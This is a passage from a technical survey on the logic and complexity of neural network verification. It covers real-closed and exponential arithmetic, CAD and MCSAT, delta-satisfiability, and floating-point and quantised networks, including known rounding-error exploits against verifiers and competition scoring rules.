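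The class ∃ℝ contains NP, because the equation x(x − 1) = 0 forces x to be 0 or 1, and 3-SAT translates directly into formulas over such variables. John Canny showed in 1988 that ∃ℝ is contained in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. It is unknown whether ∃ℝ is larger than NP, but the arguments that put ReLU queries in NP fail here. The query x² = 2 has only irrational solutions, so its counterexamples cannot be written as fractions. Rational values can also become too long to write down in polynomial time. For example, twenty squaring layers turn the input 2 into a number with more than a million binary digits.

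### Cylindrical algebraic decomposition

Tarski's algorithm is far too slow to use. The standard replacement is cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD), which George Collins published in 1975. It divides the space of variables into finitely many cells on which no polynomial in the formula changes sign, so testing one point per cell is enough to decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

Take the network N(x) = x² − x and the specification that its output is at most 1 for inputs from 0 to 2. The query is x ≥ 0 ∧ x ≤ 2 ∧ x² − x − 1 > 0. The polynomials x, x − 2 and x² − x − 1 have four roots between them: 0, 2 and (1 ± √5)/2, or about −0.618 and 1.618. These roots cut the line into nine cells, four points and five open intervals:

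| Cell | Test point | x² − x − 1 | Satisfies the query? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x < −0.618 | −1 | 1 | no, outside the region |
| x = −0.618… | the root | 0 | no |
| −0.618 < x < 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 | no |
| x = 0 | 0 | −1 | no |
| 0 < x < 1.618 | 1 | −1 | no |
| x = 1.618… | the root | 0 | no |
| 1.618 < x < 2 | 1.8 | 0.44 | yes |
| x = 2 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| x > 2 | 3 | 5 | no, outside the region |

The answer is "sat", and 1.8 is a counterexample with output 1.44. If the specification allows outputs up to 2, the last polynomial becomes x² − x − 2, with roots −1 and 2, which is not positive in any cell inside the region. The answer is then "unsat", although the output reaches 2 at x = 2. The method handles this boundary case correctly because it represents each root exactly, as the root of a given polynomial in a given interval.

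With several variables, CAD first removes them one at a time. Each removal produces polynomials in the remaining variables, whose roots mark where the number or order of roots in the removed variable can change. For the circle x² + y² = 1, removing y leaves the roots x = −1 and x = 1. A vertical line misses the circle when x < −1, touches it once at x = −1, and crosses it twice between the roots. CAD splits the vertical lines at these points, so the five parts of the x-axis give 1 + 3 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 13 cells. In the worst case, the number of cells grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables, and a network query has variables for every hidden neuron.

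### How SMT solvers search nonlinear formulas

An SMT solver avoids building the whole decomposition. In model-constructing satisfiability (MCSAT), the solver assigns real values to variables one by one, in the same search that decides the Boolean variables. When no value remains for the next variable, it uses CAD to find a cell around the chosen values where the same failure occurs, and learns a clause that excludes that cell.

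Suppose a network squares its two inputs and adds the results, and the specification requires an output of at least 1 whenever x1 + x2 > 1.5. The query is x1 + x2 > 1.5 ∧ x1² + x2² < 1.

1. The solver tries x1 = 0. Now x2 must be above 1.5 and also between −1 and 1, which is impossible.
2. The circle exists only for x1 between −1 and 1, and the line x1 + x2 = 1.5 never meets it. The line therefore stays above the circle on that whole interval, and the solver learns that x1 can't lie strictly between −1 and 1.
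3. The solver tries x1 = 2, where x2² would have to be below −3. The same failure occurs for all x1 ≥ 1 and, by symmetry, for all x1 ≤ −1. The answer is "unsat".

One failed guess excluded an interval of values, much as a learned clause about ReLU phases excludes many phase combinations. *MCSAT Modulo Transcendental Arithmetics* (2026) extends the method to the exponential and sine functions. The extension needs only a procedure that computes an interval containing the function's values over a box, and such procedures exist for many functions used in practice.

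### Products from weights and distances

Products of variables also appear in queries on networks without any curved activation if the weights are variables, as in repair. Wurm shows that deciding whether a fault in a network's stored parameters could drive it into an unsafe state is ∃ℝ-complete, even with identity activations and even when each weight may vary only within a narrow range. With fixed weights, verifying a network with identity activations takes polynomial time. Repair requires that weights exist that work for all inputs, and this added "for all" places it one level higher in a hierarchy built on ∃ℝ as the polynomial hierarchy is built on NP. According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), training is also ∃ℝ-complete, even for two layers with identity activations.

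The pre-condition can also contain squares, for example if it allows every input within a Euclidean distance ε of an image. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, notes that the usual proof of membership in NP then fails because the constraints are no longer linear, and places verification with such distances on the ∃ℝ side of the gap between NP and ∃ℝ. For a ReLU network and one ball around a fixed input, however, the problem is still in NP. Once the phases are fixed, the solver only has to find the point of a polyhedron closest to the image, which is a convex quadratic program solvable in polynomial time.

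### Sigmoid, tanh and softmax

The sigmoid is σ(z) = e^z / (1 + e^z). Multiplying out the fraction gives the constraint

y(1 + e^z) = e^z

and tanh similarly gives y(e^z + e^−z) = e^z − e^−z. Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities, and its constraint for the i-th output is y_i(e^z1 + … + e^zn) = e^zi. All three combine products with exponentials.

The exponential can sometimes be removed easily. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the query can leave it out if it is a classifier's last step and the post-condition concerns only the label. If there are two labels with scores z1 and z2, requiring a probability of at least 0.9 for the first is the same as requiring z1 − z2 ≥ ln 9. For a ReLU network this is a linear query with one irrational constant. The extreme values of z1 − z2 that linear programs find are rational, so they never equal ln 9, and computing enough digits of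 ln 9 always settles the comparison. Softmax inside a transformer's attention layers can't be removed this way.

A single hidden layer of sigmoids also reduces to polynomials. Let

S(x) = σ(2x) − σ(x)

and consider the specification that S(x) ≤ 0.2 for all x ≥ 0. With t = e^x, the query becomes

t ≥ 1 ∧ t²/(1 + t²) − t/(1 + t) > 0.2

Multiplying the second condition by its positive denominators gives t³ − 4t² + 6t + 1 < 0. This polynomial has only one real root, at about −0.15, so it is positive for every t ≥ 1 and the query is unsatisfiable.

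An upper limit on the input, such as x ≤ 2, would add the condition t ≤ e², and e² isn't a root of any nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026), a paper on planning under uncertainty, solves the same problem by treating the constant as one more variable and using Tarski's method to eliminate all the others. This leaves conditions on the signs of some polynomials at that constant. Since the constant is never a root of these polynomials, a close enough rational number gives the same signs.

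The substitution fails with a second hidden layer because exponentials then appear inside exponents. For example, σ(3σ(x)) contains e^(3t/(1 + t)). *Verisig* (2018), which presents a verifier for systems with neural network controllers, proves that reachability is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer under mild assumptions on the parameters. For deeper networks, decidability depends on an old problem in logic.

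### Tarski's exponential function problem

In the 1950s Tarski left open whether his theorem still holds if formulas may also contain the function e^x. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, prove that this question is equivalent to whether verification is decidable for networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a less common function, NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1).

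One direction is straightforward. Replacing each activation with its constraint turns a verification query into an exponential formula, so an algorithm for such formulas would settle every query. In the other direction, Isac and colleagues assume an algorithm for verification queries and recover the missing operations from the activations:

1. **Logarithm of numbers from 1 upwards.** For x ≥ 1, ln x = NLReLU(x − 1).
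2. **Logarithm of numbers between 0 and 1.** Introduce unknowns a and b with σ(a) = x and tanh(b) = x. Then ln x = a − 2b + NLReLU(x). This holds because a = ln x − ln(1 − x), 2b = ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x) and NLReLU(x) = ln(1 + x), and everything except ln x cancels. For x = 0.5, a is 0, b is about 0.549 and NLReLU(x) is about 0.405, which gives −0.693.
3. **Multiplication.** For positive p and q, the product is the number c with ln c = ln p + ln q. Other signs are separate cases.
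4. **A restricted exponential.** The function e(x) = exp(1/(1 + x²)) is the y for which ln y · (x² + 1) = 1.

The existential quantifier lets a query constrain a function's output and leave the solver to find a matching input. Here the network only computes σ(a) and tanh(b) from the inputs a and b, and the specification requires the two results to be equal.

Verification queries are existential, so these steps alone seem to cover only existential formulas. The theory of the real exponential is "model-complete", meaning that every formula has an existential equivalent, but Isac and colleagues knew of no algorithm for finding it. They therefore use a result by Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie about the restricted function e(x). For formulas with e(x) in place of e^x, an algorithm can find the existential equivalent, and deciding these formulas would be enough to decide all formulas with e^x.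 An algorithm for existential verification queries would therefore decide every sentence about the real exponential, whatever its quantifiers.

The proof uses NLReLU in both steps that recover the logarithm. For networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, Isac and colleagues prove only that verification is decidable if Tarski's problem has a positive answer, so it might be decidable even if the answer is negative. They planned to remove NLReLU from the proof. *Iterated Narrow Networks* lists the exponential, ELU, the Gaussian and arctan as activations for which exact verification is ∃ℝ-hard, but not sigmoid or tanh. *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (2023) proves a related theorem about training, that whether a sigmoid network can fit given data is decidable exactly if the existential fragment of exponential arithmetic is.

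Sine is harder to handle than the exponential because it is periodic. The condition sin(x) = 0 ∧ 3 < x < 4 defines π, and sin(πn) = 0 then forces n to be an integer. Adding multiplication lets formulas express whether a polynomial equation has integer solutions, a problem that no algorithm decides. The construction needs sine on an unbounded domain, so it doesn't apply to queries with bounded inputs.

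### Schanuel's conjecture

Macintyre and Wilkie also proved that the theory of the real exponential is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. The conjecture concerns complex numbers z1, …, zn that are linearly independent over the rationals, meaning that no linear combination of them with rational coefficients is 0 unless all the coefficients are. It states that at least n of the 2n numbers z1, …, zn, e^z1, …, e^zn are algebraically independent, meaning that no nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients is 0 at them. For example, with z1 = 1 and z2 = πi, it implies that e and π are algebraically independent. The conjecture is known to hold when all the z's are roots of nonzero polynomials with rational coefficients, as *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture* (2026) explains.

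Schanuel's conjecture matters for algorithms because they need a way to detect when two expressions are equal. Computing enough digits shows which expression is larger if their values differ, but the comparison never ends if they are equal. The conjecture implies, roughly, that such equalities hold only for algebraic reasons, which a program can search for.

The same difficulty appears in network queries. Suppose a sigmoid network has a bounded input region and the specification requires its output to be at most c. If the largest output is above c, testing more inputs at increasing precision eventually finds a counterexample. If it is below c, computing bounds on smaller and smaller boxes eventually gives a proof. Both searches run forever only if the largest output is exactly c. The open problem is therefore about exact ties, so verifiers can do useful work without solving it. Ties can arise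 even at a single input, where, as Wurm notes, it might be impossible to determine which of a network's outputs is largest.

Bollig's notes of April 2026 give the status of Tarski's problem as unknown, and it was still unknown in the autumn. In October, *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* described the theory as known to be decidable only under Schanuel's conjecture. In November, D'Aquino and Eterović (2026) still assumed the unproved conjecture to derive their main theorem in *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel*.

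### Delta-satisfiability

One practical answer is to give up on ties and allow a numerical error. Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke proposed this in 2012, and the solver dReal implements it. The user chooses a positive number δ and gives every variable a bounded range. The weakened query loosens every constraint by δ, so that t ≥ 0 becomes t ≥ −δ, and an equation s = t becomes |s − t| ≤ δ. The solver then gives one of two answers:

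- **unsat:** the original query has no solution.
- **δ-sat:** the weakened query has a solution.

An algorithm exists that always stops with a correct answer of this kind for formulas with exponentials, sines and other functions that a computer can approximate to any precision. If the original query has no solution but the weakened one does, either answer is correct.

"Unsat" therefore proves the specification, as with any relaxation, but "δ-sat" doesn't refute it. Property A, for instance, holds because the running example's output is at most 1 on the unit square, so the query y > 1 is unsatisfiable. The weakened query contains y > 1 − δ, which the input (1, 0) satisfies because the output there is 1. dReal may therefore answer "δ-sat" however small δ is, although linear arithmetic settles the original query with one case split. If the specification allows outputs up to 1.01, then with δ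 = 0.0001 the only correct answer is "unsat".

The error on the output can also be much larger than δ, because the weakening applies to every neuron. Suppose a network computes r = σ(x) and s = σ(x) in two neurons and outputs 1000r − 1000s, which is always 0. With δ = 0.001, the weakened constraints allow r to be 0.001 too high and s 0.001 too low, so the output can reach 2. A specification that the output stays below 1 then gets "δ-sat", even though the true output is always 0. With δ = 0.0001 the output can reach only about 0.2, and the solver has to return "unsat". If running the network on the solver's input shows no violation, a smaller δ may help, unless the query is a tie.

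*Verisig* makes such methods applicable to sigmoid networks by turning each network into a system that evolves over time. The function g(t) = σ(tx) equals 1/2 at t = 0 and σ(x) at t = 1, and its derivative is x · g · (1 − g). Solving this polynomial differential equation from t = 0 to t = 1 therefore computes the sigmoid. Reachability for the resulting systems is δ-decidable.

Allowing an error also lowers the complexity. *Iterated Narrow Networks* defines a version of verification in which the answer must be "yes" if some output comes within δ of the bad set and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away. Either answer is accepted in between. This version is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh, GELU and most other common activations, even with six neurons per layer. The hardness proof simulates a ReLU network with four neurons per layer using smooth neurons, which requires two more per layer.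 Under this definition, verifying smooth networks is therefore no harder than verifying ReLU networks.

### Linear bounds and branching on smooth functions

The fastest verifiers treat smooth functions much like ReLUs. They enclose the function between two lines over the range of its input, propagate the lines through the network, and split if the result is inconclusive. Where the sigmoid bends downwards, for z ≥ 0, the line through the two end points lies below the curve and any tangent lies above it. For z ≤ 0, the line through the end points lies above the curve and any tangent lies below it. If the range includes both signs, the verifier needs an upper line that is a tangent passing through or above the left end point.

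For S(x) = σ(2x) − σ(x) with x between 0 and 2, interval bounds give at most 0.982 − 0.5 = 0.482. The lines do much better:

- σ(2x) ≤ 0.691 + 0.190x, the tangent at 2x ≈ 2.13
- σ(x) ≥ 0.5 + 0.190x, the line through the end points

The slopes cancel, so S(x) ≤ 0.191. This proves the limit of 0.2 without a split, but a limit of 0.16 needs one. Splitting at x = 1 and choosing new lines for each half gives bounds of about 0.150 and 0.156, so the 0.16 limit holds. The true maximum is about 0.1501.

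Splitting a ReLU makes it linear in each branch, so it needs no further splitting, whereas a sigmoid stays curved however often the verifier splits its range. Each split brings the bounds closer to the true maximum, but they generally never reach it, so this method also fails on ties.

GenBaB, which Ladner and colleagues list among the components of α,β-CROWN, applies branch and bound to general nonlinear functions. A ReLU splits naturally at 0, but the best split point for a curved function depends on its input range. GenBaB therefore computes good split points for many ranges in advance and looks them up during the search. To choose which neuron to split, it uses its existing linear bounds to estimate the improvement from each split.

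The method also covers operations with two inputs, such as the product uv. For u and v between 0 and 1, the tightest linear conditions are uv ≥ 0, uv ≥ u + v − 1, uv ≤ u and uv ≤ v. At u = v = 0.5 they allow any value from 0 to 0.5, while the true product is 0.25. Halving the range of u halves the largest error.

Vision transformers need this because attention multiplies values that all depend on the input and applies softmax between the multiplications. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN did worse on small vision transformers than on the far larger VGGNet16, which uses ReLU activations. Loose bounds on products and softmax are a likely reason, though the specifications also differ.

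Power grids give rise to similar queries. Operators have to choose generator outputs and voltages that satisfy the equations of alternating current, and a network can quickly predict a good choice. Checking the prediction means multiplying voltages by each other and by sines and cosines of the angles between them. GenBaB includes these equations in the computation it verifies and splits on the products and trigonometric functions as it would on neurons. Since voltages and angles have limited ranges, the undecidability caused by sine on an unlimited range does not arise.

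## Floating-point, quantised and binarised networks: finite-number theories

The queries in the earlier sections describe networks that compute with exact real numbers. A network running on a chip rounds after almost every operation, so it computes a slightly different function, and a proof about the real-number network may not hold for it. Finite-number theories describe the chip's numbers exactly, but queries in them are usually harder to solve.

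### Rounding and the order of addition

In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) as 0.6. Suppose a neuron computes this sum and the specification limits its output to 0.6. The query over the real numbers is unsatisfiable, which proves the specification, but software using the 64-bit format stays within the limit only if it adds from the right. As Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) note in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, the ONNX format doesn't necessarily fix the order of operations, so the same file can give different results on different machines.

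The error is tiny here, but it can be much larger when big numbers cancel. The 32-bit format, the usual default in machine learning libraries, keeps 24 significant binary digits, so 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then leaves 0 instead of 1.

Over the reals, the running example's output is never below x1 on the unit square. This fails in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic at x1 = 0.5 + 2^−24 and x2 = 2^−25. The exact difference x1 − x2 lies halfway between the neighbouring 32-bit numbers 0.5 and 0.5 + 2^−24, and the standard rule rounds ties to the number whose last binary digit is 0, here 0.5. Adding x2 produces the same tie and again gives 0.5, so the output is 2^−24 below x1.

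Manino and colleagues give a similar example for SoftSign, the activation x / (|x| + 1), which never decreases over the reals. In 32-bit arithmetic its value is 0.9375 at 15 but about 0.93749994 at 15.00000286. The denominator for the second input falls halfway between two 32-bit numbers and rounds up, which makes the quotient too small.

### Verified networks that fail when run

Such errors matter only if the network comes very close to violating its specification. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for inputs where it does. They trained small image classifiers and checked their local robustness with MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. For each image they then did the following:

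1. Darken the image until the verifier can only just prove robustness.
2. Use the verifier to find an image in the allowed region where the original label's score is barely ahead.
3. Make random changes of up to 2 · 10^−7 to its pixels, without leaving the region, until the running network gives a different label.

One experiment used 32 images from each of two datasets and five ways of computing the network's convolutions on a CPU or GPU, for a total of 320 cases. Of these, 82 produced an image that the verifier had ruled out, including 32 with the Winograd algorithm, which is faster than the others but less accurate.

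The first two steps lead straight to the borderline cases, so these results don't show how often a user would meet one by accident. Incomplete verifiers have some protection because their bounds are loose. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the darkened ones. The protection fails if an attacker also chooses the weights. Jia and Rinard built a network with a neuron whose bias is the largest that keeps its output at zero in exact arithmetic. The rival label's score is a constant 10^−7. CROWN certified the network, but rounding errors activated the neuron and changed the label in all five implementations.

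A verifier's own arithmetic can also introduce errors. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) exploited roundoff errors to construct networks whose actual robustness differs from what a complete verifier computes.

Exact arithmetic in the verifier removes only that second problem. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that computes with exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the gap between two scores can change per unit of change in the input. It certifies an image for distance ε if the gap is larger than L · ε. Because L overestimates the network's sensitivity, this test leaves some slack that might absorb rounding errors.

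Murray found false certificates for all three networks he tested, but at distances between about 4 · 10^−8 and 2 · 10^−6, far too small to matter in practice. At the usual distances, with ordinary 8-bit images, the search found none. He then added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and cancelled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this barely changes the network, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers cause large rounding errors, as in the sum with 16,777,216. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of them, the search found an image within the certified distance that got a different label. The same method with a bias of four million produced 370 false certificates for a network that classifies colour photographs.

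Manino and colleagues translated two competition benchmarks of untampered networks into C code and reran the known counterexamples in 32-bit arithmetic. At least one counterexample still worked for 206 of the 208 refuted specifications. Rounding therefore seems to change few verdicts on ordinary networks, but a user who gets a network from an untrusted source can't rely on that.

### Three exact theories

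**Floating point.** SMT-LIB has a theory in which variables range over floating-point numbers and each operation includes its rounding rule. The query below tests whether the running example's output can be below x1 when 0 ≤ x2 ≤ x1 ≤ 1. In that region the ReLU phases are known, so the output is (x1 − x2) + x2.

```
(set-logic QF_FP)
(define-fun zero () Float32 ((_ to_fp 8 24) RNE 0.0))
(define-fun one () Float32 ((_ to_fp 8 24) RNE 1.0))
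(declare-const x1 Float32)
(declare-const x2 Float32)
(assert (and (fp.leq zero x2) (fp.leq x2 x1) (fp.leq x1 one)))
(define-fun r1 () Float32 (fp.sub RNE x1 x2))
(define-fun y () Float32 (fp.add RNE r1 x2))
(assert (fp.lt y x1))
(check-sat)
```

RNE means rounding to the nearest number, with ties going to the even one. The query is "sat", with the input given earlier as a solution, but over the reals it is "unsat". The nesting of the operations fixes their order, so the query describes one particular implementation.

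**Bit-vectors.** Quantisation replaces a network's weights and activations with small integers, often of 8 bits, to save memory and energy. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, describe a neuron of this kind in three steps:

- Compute the integer sum s = w1·x1 + … + wn·xn + b.
- Divide by a power of two and round down.
- Replace negative results with 0 and results above 2^N − 1 with 2^N − 1.

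The theory of bit-vectors covers fixed-width integers with addition, multiplication, comparison, shifts and bitwise logic. Results that don't fit in the width wrap around, so the encoding needs enough bits to hold a neuron's weighted sum. For 784 inputs and 6-bit numbers, 23 bits are always enough.

*Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (Sena, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where quantisation changes the verdict. The network computes ReLU(2·x1 − 3·x2) + ReLU(x1 + 4·x2), and its output must be at least 2.7 at the input (0.749, 0.498). Over the reals, the output is 2.745. With six binary digits after the point and rounding down, the inputs become 47/64 and 31/64, and the output is (1 + 171)/64, or about 2.69, which is below the required 2.7. Rounding the inputs to the nearest 64th instead gives 48/64 and 32/64 and an output of 2.75, which meets the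 requirement, so the verdict depends on the rounding rule as well as the number of bits.

**Propositional logic.** In a binarised network, weights and activations are only +1 or −1, so a Boolean variable can represent each activation. For example, a neuron with inputs a, b and c and weights +1, −1 and +1 outputs +1 if the weighted sum is positive. That happens exactly when at least two of the three products are +1. If "true" stands for +1, the output is

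(a ∧ ¬b) ∨ (a ∧ c) ∨ (¬b ∧ c)

Larger neurons need a small circuit that counts the positive products. A SAT solver can then decide the query without a theory solver. Henzinger and colleagues note that this approach handles networks of decent size but that binarised networks are not very common in practice.

### Bit-blasting

SMT solvers usually decide bit-vector queries by bit-blasting, which replaces every number with its separate bits and every operation with a logic circuit. Adding the two-bit numbers a1a0 and b1b0, for instance, gives

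- s0 = a0 ⊕ b0, the last bit of the sum
- c = a0 ∧ b0, the carry
- s1 = a1 ⊕ b1 ⊕ c, the next bit

where ⊕ means "exactly one of the two". The result is a large propositional formula, which the solver turns into clauses with Tseitin's transformation and passes to a SAT solver. If the formula is satisfiable, the values of the input bits are the counterexample.

Multiplying two 8-bit numbers produces 64 single-bit products, which further circuits must add up. Since a network's weights are constants, the solver can simplify much of this circuitry. A program can also share work between neurons. For example, if the query already contains 3x, the program can get 6x by shifting 3x one bit to the left.

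Floating-point operations need larger circuits. An addition has to shift one number until the two binary points line up, add, shift the result back into standard form and round it.

These theories are decidable because each variable has finitely many possible values, so a program could in principle try them all. This also holds for formulas with alternating quantifiers and for functions that are difficult to handle over the reals. For example, an 8-bit sigmoid is a table with 256 entries, so no query depends on Schanuel's conjecture, and exact ties need no special treatment. Sena and colleagues use such lookup tables to verify networks with sigmoid and tanh. But trying all values is infeasible, since an image with 784 pixels of 8 bits each has 2^6272 possible values.

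### Why machine arithmetic is harder to reason about

Over the reals, one linear program decides a ReLU query once every phase is fixed. In a quantised network, every neuron still involves rounding after the phases are fixed. Each neuron's activation function is a staircase, and Henzinger and colleagues point out that the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of bits.

Floating-point arithmetic also invalidates algebraic steps that short proofs rely on. The hand proof of Property A (the running example's output is at most 1) simplified (x1 − x2) + x2 to x1, which is invalid in 32-bit arithmetic, as the counterexample above shows. Property A still holds, but the proof needs a bound on the rounding. Rounding increases x1 − x2 by at most 2^−25, so the sum is at most 1 + 2^−25 before it is rounded. The next 32-bit number after 1 is 1 + 2^−23, so the sum rounds to at most 1. A SAT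 solver working on individual bits doesn't use this argument and has to derive the contradiction by reasoning about the carry bits.

### Complexity of quantised verification

Verifying ReLU networks over the reals is NP-complete, but Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard. Their reduction starts from Boolean formulas with alternating quantifiers and turns each variable into a bit-vector, where each bit holds the variable's value for one assignment to the universally quantified variables.

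In ∀x ∃y (x = y), x has two possible values, so the vectors for x and y have two bits each. One part of the network always outputs 01 for x, the network's input supplies the two bits of y, and the output condition requires the two vectors to be equal. The input 01 satisfies this condition, so the formula is true. In ∃y ∀x (x = y), y must not depend on x, so the network allows only 00 and 11 for y. Neither equals 01, so the formula is false.

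With k "for all" variables the vectors have 2^k bits, yet the query stays short because writing 2^k in binary takes only k + 1 digits. The theorem depends on writing widths in binary. For networks with a fixed width, such as 8 or 32 bits, a counterexample is short and can be checked by running the network, so the problem is in NP. The theorem also uses output conditions with bitwise operations on whole vectors, which the usual linear specifications don't need, as Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge. They offer the result as a partial explanation of why bit-exact tools lag behind, but it doesn't show that 8-bit networks are harder to verify in the worst case than real-valued ones.

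They give only an upper bound of NEXP, the class of problems that a nondeterministic algorithm can solve in exponential time. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) uses automata that process numbers bit by bit to obtain a PSPACE upper bound for floating-point formats with a fixed exponent width and any precision. In fixed-point addition, each bit of the result depends only on the bits in the same place and a carry. Floating-point addition must first shift the numbers into alignment, and a fixed exponent width limits how far they can shift.

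### Measured sizes and times

Henzinger and colleagues tested a 6-bit digit classifier with 52,650 parameters, about 2,600 times fewer than VGGNet16. They checked local robustness for four radii, measured in steps of the integer pixel scale:

| Radius | Solved with the earlier encoding | Solved with the improved encoding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 99 (100%) |
| 2 | 20 | 94 (95%) |
| 3 | 2 | 71 (74%) |
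| 4 | 1 | 54 (56%) |

Both versions used the bit-vector solver Boolector with the SAT solver CaDiCaL. The median time for a solved query fell from 2,798 to 5 seconds, although the improved version's median includes harder queries. Almost all the gain came from interval bounds, which showed that many neurons could never reach parts of their activation function. Without the bounds, the improved version solved 107 queries instead of 318. Choosing the smallest possible widths and reusing multiplications added only two or three solved queries each.

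Floating-point code is even harder to verify. Manino and colleagues wrote 912 C programs with known correct answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. They ran eight general software verifiers on each program, with a limit of 900 seconds of processor time. On average, the tools answered 11% of the programs correctly and 3% incorrectly. The table shows results for the two tools with the most correct answers, with wrong answers in brackets.

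| Type of program | Programs | CBMC | ESBMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 69 (7) | 72 |
| Activation functions | 57 | 23 (33) | 27 |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 22 (33) | 25 |
| Networks with a bounded slope | 108 | 55 | 16 |
| Networks built from SAT formulas | 96 | 41 (24) | 16 |
| Networks approximating a polynomial | 96 | 45 | 6 |
| Hopfield networks (recurrent) | 80 | 36 (24) | 0 |
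| Control networks from the verification competition | 296 | 80 | 0 |
| Probability density networks from the competition | 35 | 0 | 0 |

All of CBMC's wrong answers were false alarms, and only 66 of its 371 correct answers were proofs. ESBMC gave no wrong answers, but its developers include the people who ran the study. It solved the networks built from five-variable SAT formulas but only four of those built from eight-variable formulas. In the 2026 neural network competition, four tools that reason over the reals solved every instance of a similar benchmark with up to 100 variables. The gap is too wide for differences between the formulas to be the main reason.

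Newer versions of ESBMC have not clearly done better. The 2024 version solved 162 of the programs, the 2025 version solved 231 but gave ten wrong answers, and the 2026 version solved 114 with no wrong answers.

Murray's own certifier avoids bit-level reasoning. A network in floating point has no Lipschitz constant, because two inputs can be arbitrarily close and still round to outputs a fixed distance apart. Murray therefore keeps the constant L of the real-valued network and separately bounds how far rounding can move the outputs for any input within distance ε. The score gap now must exceed L · ε plus an allowance for rounding. The check takes milliseconds per input on a CPU, and Murray ran it on whole test sets, including one with 500,000 entries. It rejected every certificate that his counterexamples had refuted. All models lost little accuracy except the one for colour photographs, where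 measuring the network's rounding before deployment recovered most of the loss.

Like any incomplete method, it can't refute a specification, and its tests cover only dense ReLU networks. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq but ran a separate, unverified Python implementation. He compared it with ERAN, the only other public verifier he knew of that accounts for floating-point execution in networks of this size. ERAN's GPU version lost most of its 32-bit certificates on most of the models because its allowance for rounding was too large.

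### Dealing with the mismatch

Most neural network verifiers still reason over the reals, which a VNN-LIB 2.0 query permits if it declares its variables as "real". According to Roy and colleagues, this declaration also records that the user accepts the result may be unsound for the network as it runs. They thought excluding the many solvers that work this way would be equally undesirable, and they see the "real" type as a step towards verifiers that handle floating point soundly. Other queries use the model's own types, such as float32, but ONNX has no formal semantics yet, so even those queries don't fully determine how the network rounds.

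A verifier can also allow for rounding while keeping its speed, by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. For the sum 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3, its upper bound would be slightly above 0.6, so it could prove a limit of 0.601 but would report "unknown" for a limit of 0.6. Jia and Rinard warn that such a proof covers only the implementation it models, and that switching to Winograd convolutions or a lower-precision chip can invalidate it. They also reject verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming 0.09999, because the margin is not guaranteed to be large enough.

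Another of their suggestions is to change the network instead, making every activation a multiple of s0 and every weight a multiple of s1. Every exact weighted sum is then a multiple of s0 · s1. As long as the computing error is less than half that step, rounding to the nearest multiple restores the exact value, so every implementation agrees with the verifier.

In 2026 the competition stopped allowing a tolerance on inputs, because a tolerance could make an unsatisfiable query satisfiable. Outputs depend on rounding, so they need a separate rule. The organisers run the network on each submitted input with a fixed version of the program ONNX Runtime. If the outputs satisfy the query exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that answered "unsat" is penalised. If they satisfy it only within 10^−4, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earns full points, but tools that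 answered "unsat" are not penalised.

Suppose a query requires an output above 0.9, and the reference run gives 0.89995 on the input a tool returned. The input may be a real counterexample whose output the reference run rounded to the wrong side of 0.9. Rejecting it would penalise the tool for a numerical difference between two programs, but accepting it as proof that the query is satisfiable would penalise tools that may have correctly answered "unsatisfiable".

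Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because the reference run itself rounds. If a query on the running example is for an output below x1, a reference run that rounds as described earlier gives 0.5 at x1 = 0.5 + 2^−24 and x2 = 2^−25, which satisfies the query exactly. A verifier that had correctly proved the property over the reals would then lose 150 points.

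## Checking the solver's answer: counterexamples and proof certificates

A user can check a "sat" answer without trusting the solver, by running the network on the input the solver returns. An "unsat" answer, which establishes the specification, comes with no such evidence, so the user has to trust that a program of perhaps 20,000 lines covered every case without a mistake.

Deciding whether a specification holds is coNP-complete, so some unsatisfiable queries probably have only very long proofs, whatever proof format the solver uses. Many others have short proofs, and the proof of Property A fits in a small table.

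### When "unsat" is wrong

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer report in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that the annual competitions have exposed errors in several tools, including cases where a tool "proved" a specification that had a counterexample. Programming mistakes and the rounding errors described in the previous section can both cause such false proofs.

The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer, but the organisers usually don't know the right one. The rules described by Ladner and colleagues therefore imply that a false "unsat" is penalised only if another tool supplies a working counterexample.

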